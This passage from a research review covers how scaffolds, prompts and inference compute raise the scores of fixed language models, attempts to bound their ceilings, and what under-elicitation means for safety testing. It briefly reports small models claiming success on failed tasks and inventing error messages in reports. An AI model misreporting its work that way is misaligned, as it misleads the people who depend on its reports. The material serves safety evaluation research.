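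Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, found the same with three small models on 24 file-handling tasks. The light prompt contained little more than the task, the balanced one added a four-step process and a list of permitted files, and the strict one had six stages and detailed rules for checking the work. The number of solved tasks was:

| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
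| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion | 22 | 22 | 22 |

With the light prompt, Qwen mostly changed the wrong file or broke the output format. A little structure prevented many of these errors, but the strict prompt brought them back. Cho ran each combination only once, but a rise from 0 to 14 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Too much structure also hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, which solved 23 tasks with the light prompt and 14 with the balanced one. All the additional failures were format errors.

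Many runs with the smallest model failed because it kept repeating commands. Pi has no tool for listing a folder, so the model has to use the shell, and the folder's path contained a space. The 0.75-billion-parameter model didn't put quotation marks around the path, so the shell returned the error "too many arguments". In one run the model issued 274 such commands, 273 of them identical, until the error messages filled its context window. Nine of pi's 18 runs with this model produced that error and no files. Mingbird has a tool for listing folders and blocks repeated calls, and the same model scored 0.79 on the task when run with Mingbird.

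Wang and Huang then switched off only the rule that blocks repeated calls. The average score fell by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.61), and on eight tasks the model wrote none of the required files, though it had written some with the rule on. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because they ran each task once per condition, and individual scores for models this small often change by almost as much between runs. The rule also detected only identical calls, so in a newer version of Mingbird it didn't stop a 4-billion-parameter model from alternating between loading two sets of instructions until the run ended.

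Small models also lose track of what the task requires. Mingbird can divide work among helper agents, but only if the model's plan has at least four unfinished items. The 2-billion-parameter model wrote short, generic plans, so the helpers never started in any test. Another component shortens long command outputs to save context. This works if the model saves the full output to a file and reads it there. In one test the model did this and its score rose. In another it didn't, and it reported three error messages that were not in the log, so its average score fell from 1.00 to 0.35.

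Judging finished work is difficult for small models too. *It's Not the Size* (Cho, 2026) put the same three small models through a pipeline in which they planned, carried out, checked and, if necessary, redid each of 21 written tasks. Gemma's successes rose from 16 to 20, mainly because the pipeline restarted runs that had timed out. Qwen's fell from 20 to 18. Over a slightly larger set of tasks, Qwen's own check passed all five of its flawed answers. Llama's check led to retries on all seven of its flawed answers, but the retries didn't fix them. Gemma passed a 542-character report as within a 500-character limit, an error one line of ordinary code would have caught.

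Small models with more parameters have the same weakness. In one task described in *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. On a fairly easy set of 100 command-line tasks, it overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points before starting, compared with 13 for the stronger GLM-5.2. A scaffold therefore can't rely on Qwen3.5-9B's confidence to decide when to try again or pass the task to a stronger model.

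A scaffold can do some of the checking instead of leaving it to the model. Mingbird does not let a run end if required files are missing or tests fail. In one experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, switching off most of these checks and a related reminder lowered the average score from 0.86 to 0.71. Telling the model in the prompt to check its own files did not help. The score fell slightly with both Mingbird (from 0.85 to 0.80) and goose (from 0.33 to 0.28). In the later experiment with other small models, however, Mingbird's checks had no clear effect on the average. Enforced checks can help more than an instruction to be careful, but they do little for a model that never reaches the point of claiming to be finished.

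### Strong models that wrote scaffolds for a weaker one

The strongest evidence that a scaffold can rescue a weak model comes from *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The benchmarks tested *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want.

Each builder model worked in a coding agent such as Claude Code, with 195 labelled examples and no internet access. It wrote a scaffold, tested it on the examples, studied the errors and revised it, usually for about five rounds. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions from four benchmarks without further help from the builder.

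With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.49 and the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62. All 57 scaffolds improved GPT-5.4-mini, with a mean score of 0.76. The best, written by GPT-5.5, scored 0.91, and a human-designed scaffold for such questions scored 0.94.

The table compares the plain prompt with scaffolds by two of the builders, one of which was GPT-5.4-mini itself. The last column gives the average share of questions that code answered without calling GPT-5.4-mini. That average covers 18 runs, by several builders, for which Qian and colleagues had records.

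| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Built by GPT-5.4-mini | Built by GPT-5.5 | Answered by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 65% | 80% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 62% | 84% | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 47% | 86% | 36% |

BigToM's questions usually depend on whether a character saw something change. A program can find the sentence that settles this and choose the answer by a fixed rule. In Hi-ToM, people move objects between containers while others come and go, so a program can often track who saw what. MuMA-ToM uses free-form dialogue, which is much harder to turn into rules.

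All 57 scaffolds enforced a strict answer format, and 54 recognised which benchmark a question came from and adapted to it. Many also had special logic for questions about which option is *least* likely. Only 3 used voting, and 7 had a separate verification step. The share of questions answered by code correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.72), but this doesn't prove that more code raised scores, because stronger builders may have written both more code and better code.

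Part of the gain probably came from fixing a prompt or answer format that had kept scores below what the models could achieve. GPT-5.4-mini scored 41% with the plain prompt on MMToM-QA, where random guessing should score about 50% because each question has two options. Gemini-3.5-flash scored 98% on MuMA-ToM with a plain prompt but only 49% on BigToM, whose questions also have two options. Every scaffold enforced the answer format, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from that alone.

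Scaffolds helped Gemini-3.5-flash less, raising its average score from 0.76 to 0.87, with almost all the gain on BigToM. Scaffolds lowered its score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where the score was already high.

The remaining errors were mostly on questions where fixed rules worked least well. With the eight best scaffolds, accuracy on Hi-ToM was 99.9% for questions about where an object really was, 81% for questions about what one person believed, and 70% for questions with four nested levels of belief (what one person thinks another thinks, and so on). Deception made the questions harder still. On MMToM-QA, accuracy was lowest on questions about a person's goals, which the system had to infer from ambiguous actions.

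### Whose ability the score measures

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code that answered essentially every question, and the score was 0.88. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing, so the score measures how well Opus could write a program for these benchmarks. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with a far weaker model would hardly have changed the score.

In the best run, which was only slightly different, code answered 86% of the questions and left about 550 for GPT-5.4-mini. The whole system got about 3,570 right, so code produced at least about 85% of the correct answers, even if GPT-5.4-mini made no mistakes. Qian and colleagues call the builder a "compiler of task competence", which describes this result better than saying the scaffold brought out what the weak model could already do.

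Other runs relied more on the weak model, GPT-5.4-mini. In one, code answered only 10% of the questions, but the score was still 0.66, 17 points higher than with the plain prompt. Most of that gain probably came from better answers by the model.

GPT-5.4-mini also built scaffolds for itself, which averaged 0.68, about half the gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds. This is a partial exception to STOP, where GPT-3.5 could not improve its own scaffold, though GPT-5.4-mini had labelled examples and a modern coding agent. About 62% of its gain came from BigToM, the easiest benchmark, for which it could write rules. It gained almost nothing on MuMA-ToM, where the rules were hard to find.

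Whether to count the builder's contribution depends on what the score is for. Someone measuring what a finished system can do should count it, since the scaffold still works without its builder. But an estimate of a fixed model's ceiling has to specify which scaffolds are allowed. If any program is allowed, every model's ceiling on an arithmetic test is 100%, because the scaffold could be a calculator. If the ceiling is meant to describe the model, it should exclude scaffolds that would score about as well without the model. HarnessX's large gains with a 9-billion-parameter model raise the same problem, since Claude Opus 4.6 wrote those scaffolds.

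Mingbird supplies less of the answer. Its rules stop loops and check for files, but the model still has to write the literature review or the code. Small models' high scores with Mingbird are therefore better evidence of hidden ability than GPT-5.4-mini's 0.91, even though the checks are shallow.

### Can a scaffold supply ability?

Among the small models, a scaffold could add more points to a weaker model than to a stronger one, and a score of zero could rise. With the 0.75-billion model, Mingbird scored nearly four times as high as pi, but with the 4.7-billion model it scored only 8% higher. Qwen went from 0 to 14 solved tasks when Cho changed the prompt. These results contradict a literal reading of the claim, sometimes made, that a scaffold multiplies a model's ability but can't supply it, because multiplying would give strong models the most points and leave a score of zero unchanged.

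A better approximation separates two ways of failing:

score = r × c

A model's score is r × c, where r is the chance that a run stays on track until it produces a finished result and c is the chance that a finished result is right. A model with r = 0.2 and c = 0.8 scores 16%. A scaffold that prevents every loop, format error and early stop raises r to 1 and the score to 80%. If r is already 0.9, the same scaffold raises the score only from 72% to 80%. If c is 0.1, the score cannot exceed 10%, however high r is.

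The smallest model's failures fit this fairly well. Runs in which the other scaffold left no files accounted for 51% of Mingbird's lead over pi, 68% over goose and 72% over OpenCode.

The claim that scaffolds can't supply ability holds best for scaffolds that only organise the model's own work. Cho classifies timeouts and formatting errors as failures that a scaffold can fix, and invented facts as a limit of the model. But a scaffold with a search engine can supply missing facts, and a program written by a stronger model can supply the whole solution. Both raise c without changing the weights.

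A low score in one set-up is weak evidence that c is low. Llama 3.2 never solved more than 5 of Cho's 24 file-handling tasks, but on the 21 written tasks its score rose from 9 to 17 when Cho merely marked where the task began and where the answer should go. Its earlier content had mostly been usable, but in the wrong format. The logs can often show which factor is responsible. Hundreds of identical commands or an empty folder suggest a low r, which a better scaffold may fix with little effort, while complete but wrong work suggests a low c.

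## Attempts to calculate a ceiling

Logs can suggest that a better scaffold would help, but showing that every scaffold would fail requires an upper bound, a level of performance that no permitted method can exceed. Researchers have tried to find one using complexity theory and a statistical method for counting wildlife. One competition entrant inferred a limit after a long search stopped finding improvements.

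### Why a bound needs a stated class of methods

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, define a scaffold as any algorithm that can call the model. That includes programs that solve the task without calling it, so without further limits on the scaffold, the ceiling is 100% on any test that some program can pass.

Banning outside code doesn't produce a limit either. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic language model that reads texts of limited length can't run every algorithm, because it has only finitely many possible states. But when Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a read-write memory, without changing the model's weights, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can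 run any algorithm.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses the model's own output in place of the separate memory. At each step, the model reads two symbols near the front of a long text and adds one or two symbols to the end, and then the reading position moves forward by one. A list of 1,857 rules for what to add is enough to imitate a universal Turing machine. An automated search found a prompt with which an open Llama 4 model followed all 1,857 correctly. Small untrained models with random weights could follow the rules too, although the researchers had to train separate networks to translate the symbols into and out of a form that worked with each model.

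Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that when a model fails at something computable, a different prompt would in principle have worked. This is true but doesn't help much in estimating what a model can do. In their construction, the prompt contains the program, and the model only applies the rules, as a processor would. Somebody has to write the program first, and running it may take an enormous number of steps. The result also holds for a random network, so it can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a useless one. In their account, training makes it easier for people to find a prompt that works.

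A ceiling calculation must therefore specify what information the prompt and tools may contain, as well as the permitted methods and the budget. Hard limits exist once some of these are fixed. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple example in which the right answer is "yes" if two coin flips differ and "no" if they match, but the system is given only one of the results. Both answers are equally likely whichever result it is given, so no amount of reasoning can raise its average accuracy above 50%. A tool that reveals the other result removes this limit.

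This is a true upper bound on what the system could do with the same information and tools. But it only applies when the system lacks some of the information it needs, so it sets no limit on a mathematics problem whose statement contains everything needed. Liu also shows that an upgrade can raise the best achievable result with an unlimited budget but lower it with a fixed one, if the new system needs more resources to do what the old one did. Ranking two scaffolds by ceilings that ignore the budget can therefore give the wrong order for someone whose budget is fixed.

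### A proof about search

Gai and colleagues asked whether training can make a model do by itself what it does with a scaffold. They proved that, for one kind of problem and under a widely believed assumption, training can't do this if the model's reasoning is short.

The problem is to determine whether a route exists from a start to a target, given a map of N places and the one-way streets between them. The scaffold queries the model only on whether a street leads directly from one place to another. It marks every place one street from the start, then every unmarked place one street from those, and continues until it finds no new places. A route exists if the target is marked by the end. This takes at most N² queries and about 3N bits of notes. For 1,000 places, that is at most a million queries, each very easy.

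Without the scaffold, the model has to answer from the whole map. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. The complexity class TC0 has a similar restriction. It contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, where the number of components grows at most polynomially with the input's length (for example, as its square or cube) and some components can take a majority vote of their inputs. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in a single pass can't solve any problem outside TC0.

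The class NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, if it may guess at each step and only has to succeed for some series of guesses. Route finding is in NL because the machine can guess each next street and needs to remember only where it is and how many steps it has taken. It is also one of the hardest problems in NL, since a simple circuit can translate any other NL problem into a question about routes. If a TC0 circuit could find routes, TC0 would contain all of NL. Gai and colleagues assume that it doesn't, which implies that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can answer correctly for every map in one pass.

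A little written reasoning doesn't change this. The proof still holds if the number of reasoning tokens grows as the logarithm of the input's length. A map of 1,000 places takes a million bits, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. With only two possible tokens, there are 2^20, or about a million, chains of 20 tokens. A circuit can check them all in parallel, which adds only two layers. A larger vocabulary or a fixed multiple of 20 tokens allows many more chains, but their number still grows only polynomially with the map's size, so the model stays within TC0.

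Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and the proof doesn't cover chains that grow faster than the logarithm. It also concerns maps of every size, so a given model might still handle all the maps anyone shows it. The larger problem for calculating a ceiling is that the theorem limits only what the model can do without a scaffold. The scaffold in the proof also does the whole search, while the model only looks up entries in a table, which a line of ordinary code could do. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that training will replace every scaffold, but a tester can't use it to rule out a dangerous ability.

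Gai and colleagues looked for the same gap in experiments. They trained tiny transformers, with 0.68 million parameters, to solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box to a target. One scaffold ran A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first, and used the model to pick two moves to consider at each position. With this scaffold, the model solved 99% of puzzles like those in the training data. Student models of the same size learned from records of these searches and had to write out the search themselves. They solved far fewer puzzles, and more records and longer training helped little. Making the student more than 50 times larger reduced the gap from 65 percentage points to 13. With a different scaffold, which backs up a step when a verifier indicates poor prospects, the largest students outperformed the scaffolded model they learned from.

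On a 20-step arithmetic task, a model without a scaffold matched its scaffolded version only after learning to write out at least 19 of the steps. This comparison overstates the scaffold's benefit, because its verifier had access to the correct next step and rejected everything else.

The most realistic test used competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. The scaffold had the model write many solutions and merge them in stages. With 85 calls per problem, it scored 43.6%, against about 31% for a single attempt. A "student" copy of the model, trained on records of such runs to do the whole process in one reply, levelled off near 36%, keeping about 40% of the gain. A 4-billion-parameter student scored higher than the scaffolded 1.7-billion-parameter model. Gai and colleagues infer that the smaller student lacked capacity, but the larger model was probably better at mathematics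 to begin with. The students' replies were much longer than the short chains in the theorem, so the theorem can't explain why the smaller student fell short. The training method may be part of the reason.

They also tried the merging scaffold on QED-Nano, a small model trained specifically to write olympiad proofs. Five to seven calls did not clearly improve on one, but forty did. The record of a forty-call run is about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times what the model can read at once. Developers could not train the model on complete records of that length, so they would probably have to rely on the scaffold for this gain.

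### Counting undiscovered prompt fragments

Ecologists estimate how many species live in an area from how often their surveys find the same ones. If many species turn up only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. If nearly all turn up repeatedly, the list is almost complete. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, apply this method, known as capture–recapture, to prompts. Their "species" are short instructions that can change a model's score, such as "no filler words". They collected these fragments by asking language models for suggestions and by extracting edits from GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts automatically. The estimated total is

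N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

where S is the number of different fragments found, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a search finds 40 fragments, 20 of them once and 10 twice. Then N = 40 + 20×19/(2×11), or about 57, so roughly 17 are still undiscovered. If 30 had turned up once and only 3 twice, the estimate would be about 149. The formula is designed to give a minimum, so the true number may be higher.

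The missing fragments only matter if they would raise the score. Spangher and colleagues therefore added fragments to a prompt one at a time, starting with those that had helped most individually, and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = a − b × k^(−c)

Here k is the number of fragments in the prompt. The last term shrinks towards zero as k grows, so a is the predicted ceiling.

They tested this with Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks. Their best prompts beat GEPA's by 3.5 to 7.7 points on four of them, with no significant difference on the other two. The curves predicted little further improvement. Adding 50 more fragments would change the score by at most 1 point on four benchmarks and by about 3 points on HoVer, which tests whether claims agree with several documents. On LiveBench, a mixed set of questions, two plausible curve shapes gave ceilings 5.5 points apart.

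These predicted gains are small partly because of the method. The formula for the curve makes it level off whether or not the real scores would. On AIME, the original fit put the ceiling at 48%, although one of the prompts used to fit the curve had already scored 63%. Spangher and colleagues then required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best observed score. On five of the six benchmarks, the ceiling came out exactly equal to that score, so undiscovered fragments add nothing by assumption. The "remaining gain" in those cases is the difference between the last prompt's score and the best prompt's score. On the sixth benchmark, LiveBench, the ceiling was 1 point above the best observed score.

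There is also evidence that the undiscovered fragments would add more than the curve implies. On HotpotQA, fragments that turned up only once added 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.4 for those that turned up three or more times. The pattern held on four of the five benchmarks tested. Undiscovered fragments are presumably more like the rare ones.

The estimate of how many fragments are missing depends heavily on which model suggests them. For HotpotQA, the estimated total was 337 with Qwen3-8B and 1,061 with a stronger model. Leaving out one round of sampling at a time changed the 337 to values between 159 and 498. The estimate also depends on when two wordings count as the same fragment. Under a strict matching rule, almost every fragment was new and the supply seemed unlimited.

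Some prompts, such as those that work through their tone or by giving the model a persona, don't break down into fragments. The method could also miss fragments that help only in combination, but Spangher and colleagues tested 120 random pairs of rejected fragments on HoVer and found none that helped.

They also tested the curves by fitting each one to the early scores and predicting the later ones. The median error was about 2 points for predictions up to eight fragments ahead. That is respectable for a forecast, but a ceiling has to meet a stricter standard because later scores should almost never exceed it. They allowed 5% of later scores to exceed the ceiling, but 27% did. Requiring the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far reduced this to 8%. The scores also depend on chance in the search. When they repeated the selection twice with the same HoVer fragments, the resulting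 prompts scored about 3 points lower than the original, a difference as large as HoVer's whole predicted gain.

So the method gives only a rough estimate of what more of the same search would find. Spangher and colleagues call their ceiling "never a bound over all prompts". They note that the best possible prompt would trivially score 100% on a benchmark with fixed answers, presumably because it could contain the answers.

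Spangher and colleagues also tested whether some concepts remain hard to explain even as models improve. One model labelled texts according to a concept, and another had to work out the rule from the labels. Scores for 65 of the 1,270 concepts seemed to level off below a reference score, and many of these concepts related to identity or social groups. But when the researchers measured the models' strength in other ways, the number fell to 12 or rose to 273. A ceiling estimated from a fitted curve can therefore depend as much on how the analyst measures model strength as on the models themselves.

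### A plateau after 45 prompts

*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) describes much simpler evidence, a long search that seemed to stop making progress. The task came from a competition to write one prompt that helps language models decide whether one equation implies another. The equations describe an operation that combines two elements, like multiplication but without any of its usual rules. For instance, x·y = y·x does not imply (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). An implication has to hold for every possible operation, so a single counterexample disproves it.

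Over five weeks, Cázares tried more than 45 prompts, mostly with the open model gpt-oss-120b. On 400 hard problems, the model scored 59.75% with no advice, and 71.8% and 79.25% with the two prompts that Cázares tested on the full set. Cázares calls the range from 71% to 79% a "single-prompt ceiling", or more cautiously a "saturation region". But the range comes from just those two prompts. Cázares tested most of the others on only 50 problems, where a score near 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

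The better prompt differed from the other mainly in putting a quick test for "yes" before the table of counterexamples instead of after it. If reordering a prompt can add 7.5 points after weeks of work, the search had probably not reached a firm limit. But the gain did not carry over to the competition's official test, where the reordered prompt scored 55.5%, the older prompt scored 65.3%, and the model with no advice scored 56.3%. Cázares attributes this to the test's different mix of problems, though the company running the model and the token limit had also changed.

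Other entrants did get past 79%. One, who named their prompt "overfitted", scored 81.3% on the official version of the same problem set and 51% on another hard set. A different prompt scored 99% on that other set and 56.3% on the first. Both prompts probably relied on patterns specific to the problems their authors had practised on. Of 13 entries with results on both sets, only one scored above 65% on each. The competition shows how hard it is to write a prompt that works on unfamiliar problems, which a score on one fixed test can't measure.

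Cázares gives two reasons why the plateau might be fundamental. The first is that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind, but that can't limit scores here because the test only uses pairs of equations whose answers mathematicians already know. The second, more convincing reason is that merging a prompt that recognised "yes" well with one that recognised "no" well gave a prompt that performed close to the average of the two on both kinds of answer. Cázares infers that a fixed text can't reliably make the model choose the right strategy for each problem.

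A scaffold might do better by running both prompts and comparing the results, or by calling a program that searches for small counterexamples, which Cázares suggests as a way past the plateau. The competition allowed neither, so the plateau applies to one fixed prompt, without tools, on this model. Even under those conditions, the best prompt found gives only a lower bound on the ceiling, and 45 attempts by one person are mainly evidence about what that person's next attempt would achieve.

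## How much room forecasts and safety margins should leave

Nobody can yet calculate a useful upper limit on how well a fixed model can perform, but forecasters and safety testers still have to make some assumption about how much its performance will improve. The most direct evidence is how much the performance of earlier models improved in the months after their release.

### Older models under later methods

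GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, fixed 23.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent scaffold. By late October, the same version of the model had fixed 38.8% with Agentless, a scaffold by Xia, Deng and colleagues. Agentless takes the model through fixed steps instead of an agent loop: find the relevant files, narrow the search to a few lines, write several possible repairs, and run tests to help choose one. On a set of 300 bugs, it cost about 70 cents per bug, less than a third of what its developers listed for SWE-agent.

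GPT-4o improved far more on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. With a direct prompt, it solved 5% of a hidden set. Five weeks after the model's release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a method in which GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short programs per puzzle. Software ran each program on the example grids, and the model revised the ones that came close. The ARC Prize organisers later listed the method at 43% on the hidden set. Greenblatt developed the method in about six days.

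In July 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had just found that the model earned 31.6% of the points when it could submit the best of 32 answers. Huang and Yang had the model write a proof, check it for gaps as a strict grader would, and correct them until the proof passed several checks in a row. They judged five of the six final proofs correct, worth 83.3% of the points, which equals the scores OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that month for unreleased systems. The comparison with MathArena is not entirely fair, because Huang and Yang graded the proofs themselves and their first runs included a hint about the method for two problems.

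| Model and test | Earlier | Later | Time since release | Extra cost | Gain on the S-curve's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SWE-bench Verified | 23.2% | 38.8% | 5 months | none | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI | 5% | 43% | 5 weeks | about 8,000 programs per puzzle | 2.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 Olympiad | 31.6% | 83.3% | 4 months | repeated rounds of proof and checking | 2.38 |

METR's better scaffold gained 0.36 on this scale with GPT-4 in 2024. The surprises were two to seven times as large, and in each case the weights stayed fixed. The two largest gains came from using a lot of inference compute along with some way of rejecting wrong answers. In ARC-AGI, the example grids provide a ready-made test for every program. The Olympiad result is more surprising because the model had to find the errors in its own proofs, which the small models in Cho's experiments couldn't do even for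 much simpler work.

People remember these cases because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate the typical gain. Most attempts to improve a model's score achieve little and get no attention. Published examples include Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison of four search methods, which found no clear winner, and the 35 releases of Qwen Code that brought no significant improvement.

The record is also biased in the other direction. All three gains arrived within six months of the model's release, when interest in it was greatest. After that, most researchers move on to a newer model, and hardly anyone pays to test the old one with methods from two years later. An old model's best published score may therefore stop rising because people stopped trying to improve it. A better record would choose a list of models in advance and apply each year's best methods to all of them.

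### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) addressed this uncertainty with two forecasts, one for simple scaffolds and one for the best available. Starace cites the paper's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, which were 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. That 29-point gap equals 1.2 on the S-curve's scale.

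Some of the 29-point gap may come from training. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and in its own tests the June version scored 33.4% and the October version 49.0%. If the low end of the gap comes from the June version and the high end from the October version, scaffolding accounts for only part of the difference.

The forecasts for the beginning of 2026 were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The actual scores were much closer together. Claude 4 Opus, a model from May 2025, had already scored 67.6% with the minimal mini-swe-agent scaffold, above the low forecast. The best score then stalled at about 81%, below the high forecast. The forecasts had in effect extended the old gap, but it shrank, as it would if developers were training their models to do what better scaffolds had supplied. However, Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold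 from mini-swe-agent, and by then faults in the benchmark were limiting the top scores.

Anyone who forecasts from a single series of scores, such as METR's time horizons, makes a similar assumption without stating it. According to Starace, METR's paper on time horizons treats the published numbers as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and put less work into the others. If the effort per model stayed constant, the trend could still be right even if every point was too low. If newer models got more effort, or needed less, the slope would be wrong too.

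Agents' rankings seem less sensitive to scaffolding than their absolute scores. Starace describes a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of absolute scores got worse, but the order of the agents remained stable. Forecasting which model will lead therefore requires less knowledge of elicitation than forecasting when some model will cross a danger level.

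### How far published evaluations trail the best models

A policymaker looking for evidence about what AI can do will mostly find papers on models that others had already surpassed. *Frontier Lag* measures how far behind those models were. Its search found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026, of which 18,574 evaluated language models. For each paper with enough data, it compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks and assigns GPT-5 a value of 150.

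The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. A 10.45-point gap is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The exact size of the gap depends on when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date, so *Frontier Lag* estimated it for the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Papers that report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so the gap for the rest could lie anywhere between the two figures.

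*Frontier Lag* calls this a "publication elicitation gap", but the number mostly reflects the choice of an old or cheap model and doesn't measure how much more the tested model could have done. The audit's evidence on elicitation concerns what papers leave out. Only 21.2% of full texts on reasoning models, and 2.2% of abstracts, disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole.

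Several such shortcomings can compound. If nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, each retain 90% of a model's performance and their effects are independent, only 39% remains. *Frontier Lag* gives a similar worked example that ends at 12% of the best system's performance, but it acknowledges that four of the factors also involve a change of model. Independence is as doubtful here as it was for multiplying compute-equivalent gains, since a model that reasons well may make up for a poor prompt.

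The practical danger is adding the margin to the wrong baseline. If a paper reports that "AI" fails at a task but tested a small model from two years earlier with its reasoning switched off, a reader who allows for a modest improvement from better scaffolding will badly underestimate current models.

### The dispute over an overhang

In AI forecasting, an *overhang* is ability that a model has but nobody has brought out yet. Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argued in *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* that today's overhang is large. Most of what people now know GPT-3 can do was unknown when OpenAI released it. Companies must divide their effort between studying the current model and building the next one, and competition pushes them towards building, so they replace each model before anyone has found out what it can do. If he is right,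 a model may have passed a "red line", an agreed level of danger, well before a test shows it. *Agency overhang as a proxy for sharp left turn*, a proposal for a research project, starts from the same hypothesis because prompting and scaffolding methods are still new.

One commenter replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the capability that is easy to elicit. The commenter accepted that models might be under-elicited on messy tasks whose results are hard to check, but suggested bounding the gap by assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at those tasks as it is at the kinds it was trained for. Very large spending on inference might add the equivalent of 6 to 12 months of progress, but the cost would make it somewhat impractical.

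The figure of 6 to 12 months was a guess, though one case happens to fit it. With high elicitation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%, just short of the 64.9% that Claude 4 Sonnet scored in mini-swe-agent. Claude 4 Sonnet came out 7 months after the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11 months after the first. But a better scaffold also raised Claude 4 Sonnet to about 72%, so the older model still trailed when both had good scaffolds. This is also only one model on one benchmark, in a field where developers had strong incentives to build good scaffolds.

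The proposed bound is useful, but it assumes two things. The first is that the model isn't better suited to the messy task than to the tasks it was trained for. The commenter noted that narrow superhuman abilities would be another source of overhang, though nobody had seen much of this. The second is that someone can translate a programming score into a level of skill at, say, planning a biological attack. The commenter thought it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort could make models much more helpful with biological weapons, which would make models with published weights more dangerous than they seem.

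Other readers doubted that better scaffolding would add much. One asked for a concrete task that current models fail at but could do with some general scaffold, and said the failures they saw looked like limits of intelligence. They added that writing a detailed prompt takes human work for each task, so some of the credit belongs to the human. Another pointed out that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with just a command line and 74% with more elaborate help. They also doubted that the best scaffold of three years from now would help more than waiting six months for a better model.

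Alfour answered that people will know far more about using models in three years than they do now, just as they know more today than three years ago, so a failure to name examples proves little. That is fair, and the olympiad result would have been hard to name in advance. But the same argument could be made however often people failed to find hidden ability, so it can't be used to estimate how much there is. Another commenter asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation, which is easier to test. Researchers could answer this with the advance list of models described above, but for most tasks nobody has done so.

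In the last rejoinder, about unknown unknowns, one reader argued that current elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, and that the failure might come gradually. Part of the gap could then already be opening unnoticed, since testers can't see what they are missing. The reader thought a rough bound may be useful but isn't enough for high assurance. The reader also objected that even if today's reasoning modes are a decent use of inference compute, there could be a much better one.

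The objection about compute is logically correct, and AISI's rising curves give it some empirical support. The argument about advanced systems is more speculative, as the reader admitted. It supports keeping some protections in place that don't depend on a capability estimate, but it can't be used to set the size of a margin, because any finite margin might be too small.

### Agents that stop too early

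Some of the best recent evidence for a large overhang comes from a June 2026 experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would like. It could learn the judge's preferences by submitting poems for a fixed number of scores. General changes to the prompt and scaffold roughly doubled the final result at every limit tested.

One such change was a short note saying that the task was learnable, that a nearly perfect prompt existed and that a score of 4 was far from the best. Opus used no more of its budget with the note, but it spent more tokens thinking about each result. With GPT-5.5 instead of Opus and a budget of 1,000 scores, the note alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale.

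The researchers also tried to make the agent use more of its budget, since with large budgets it gave up long before the end:

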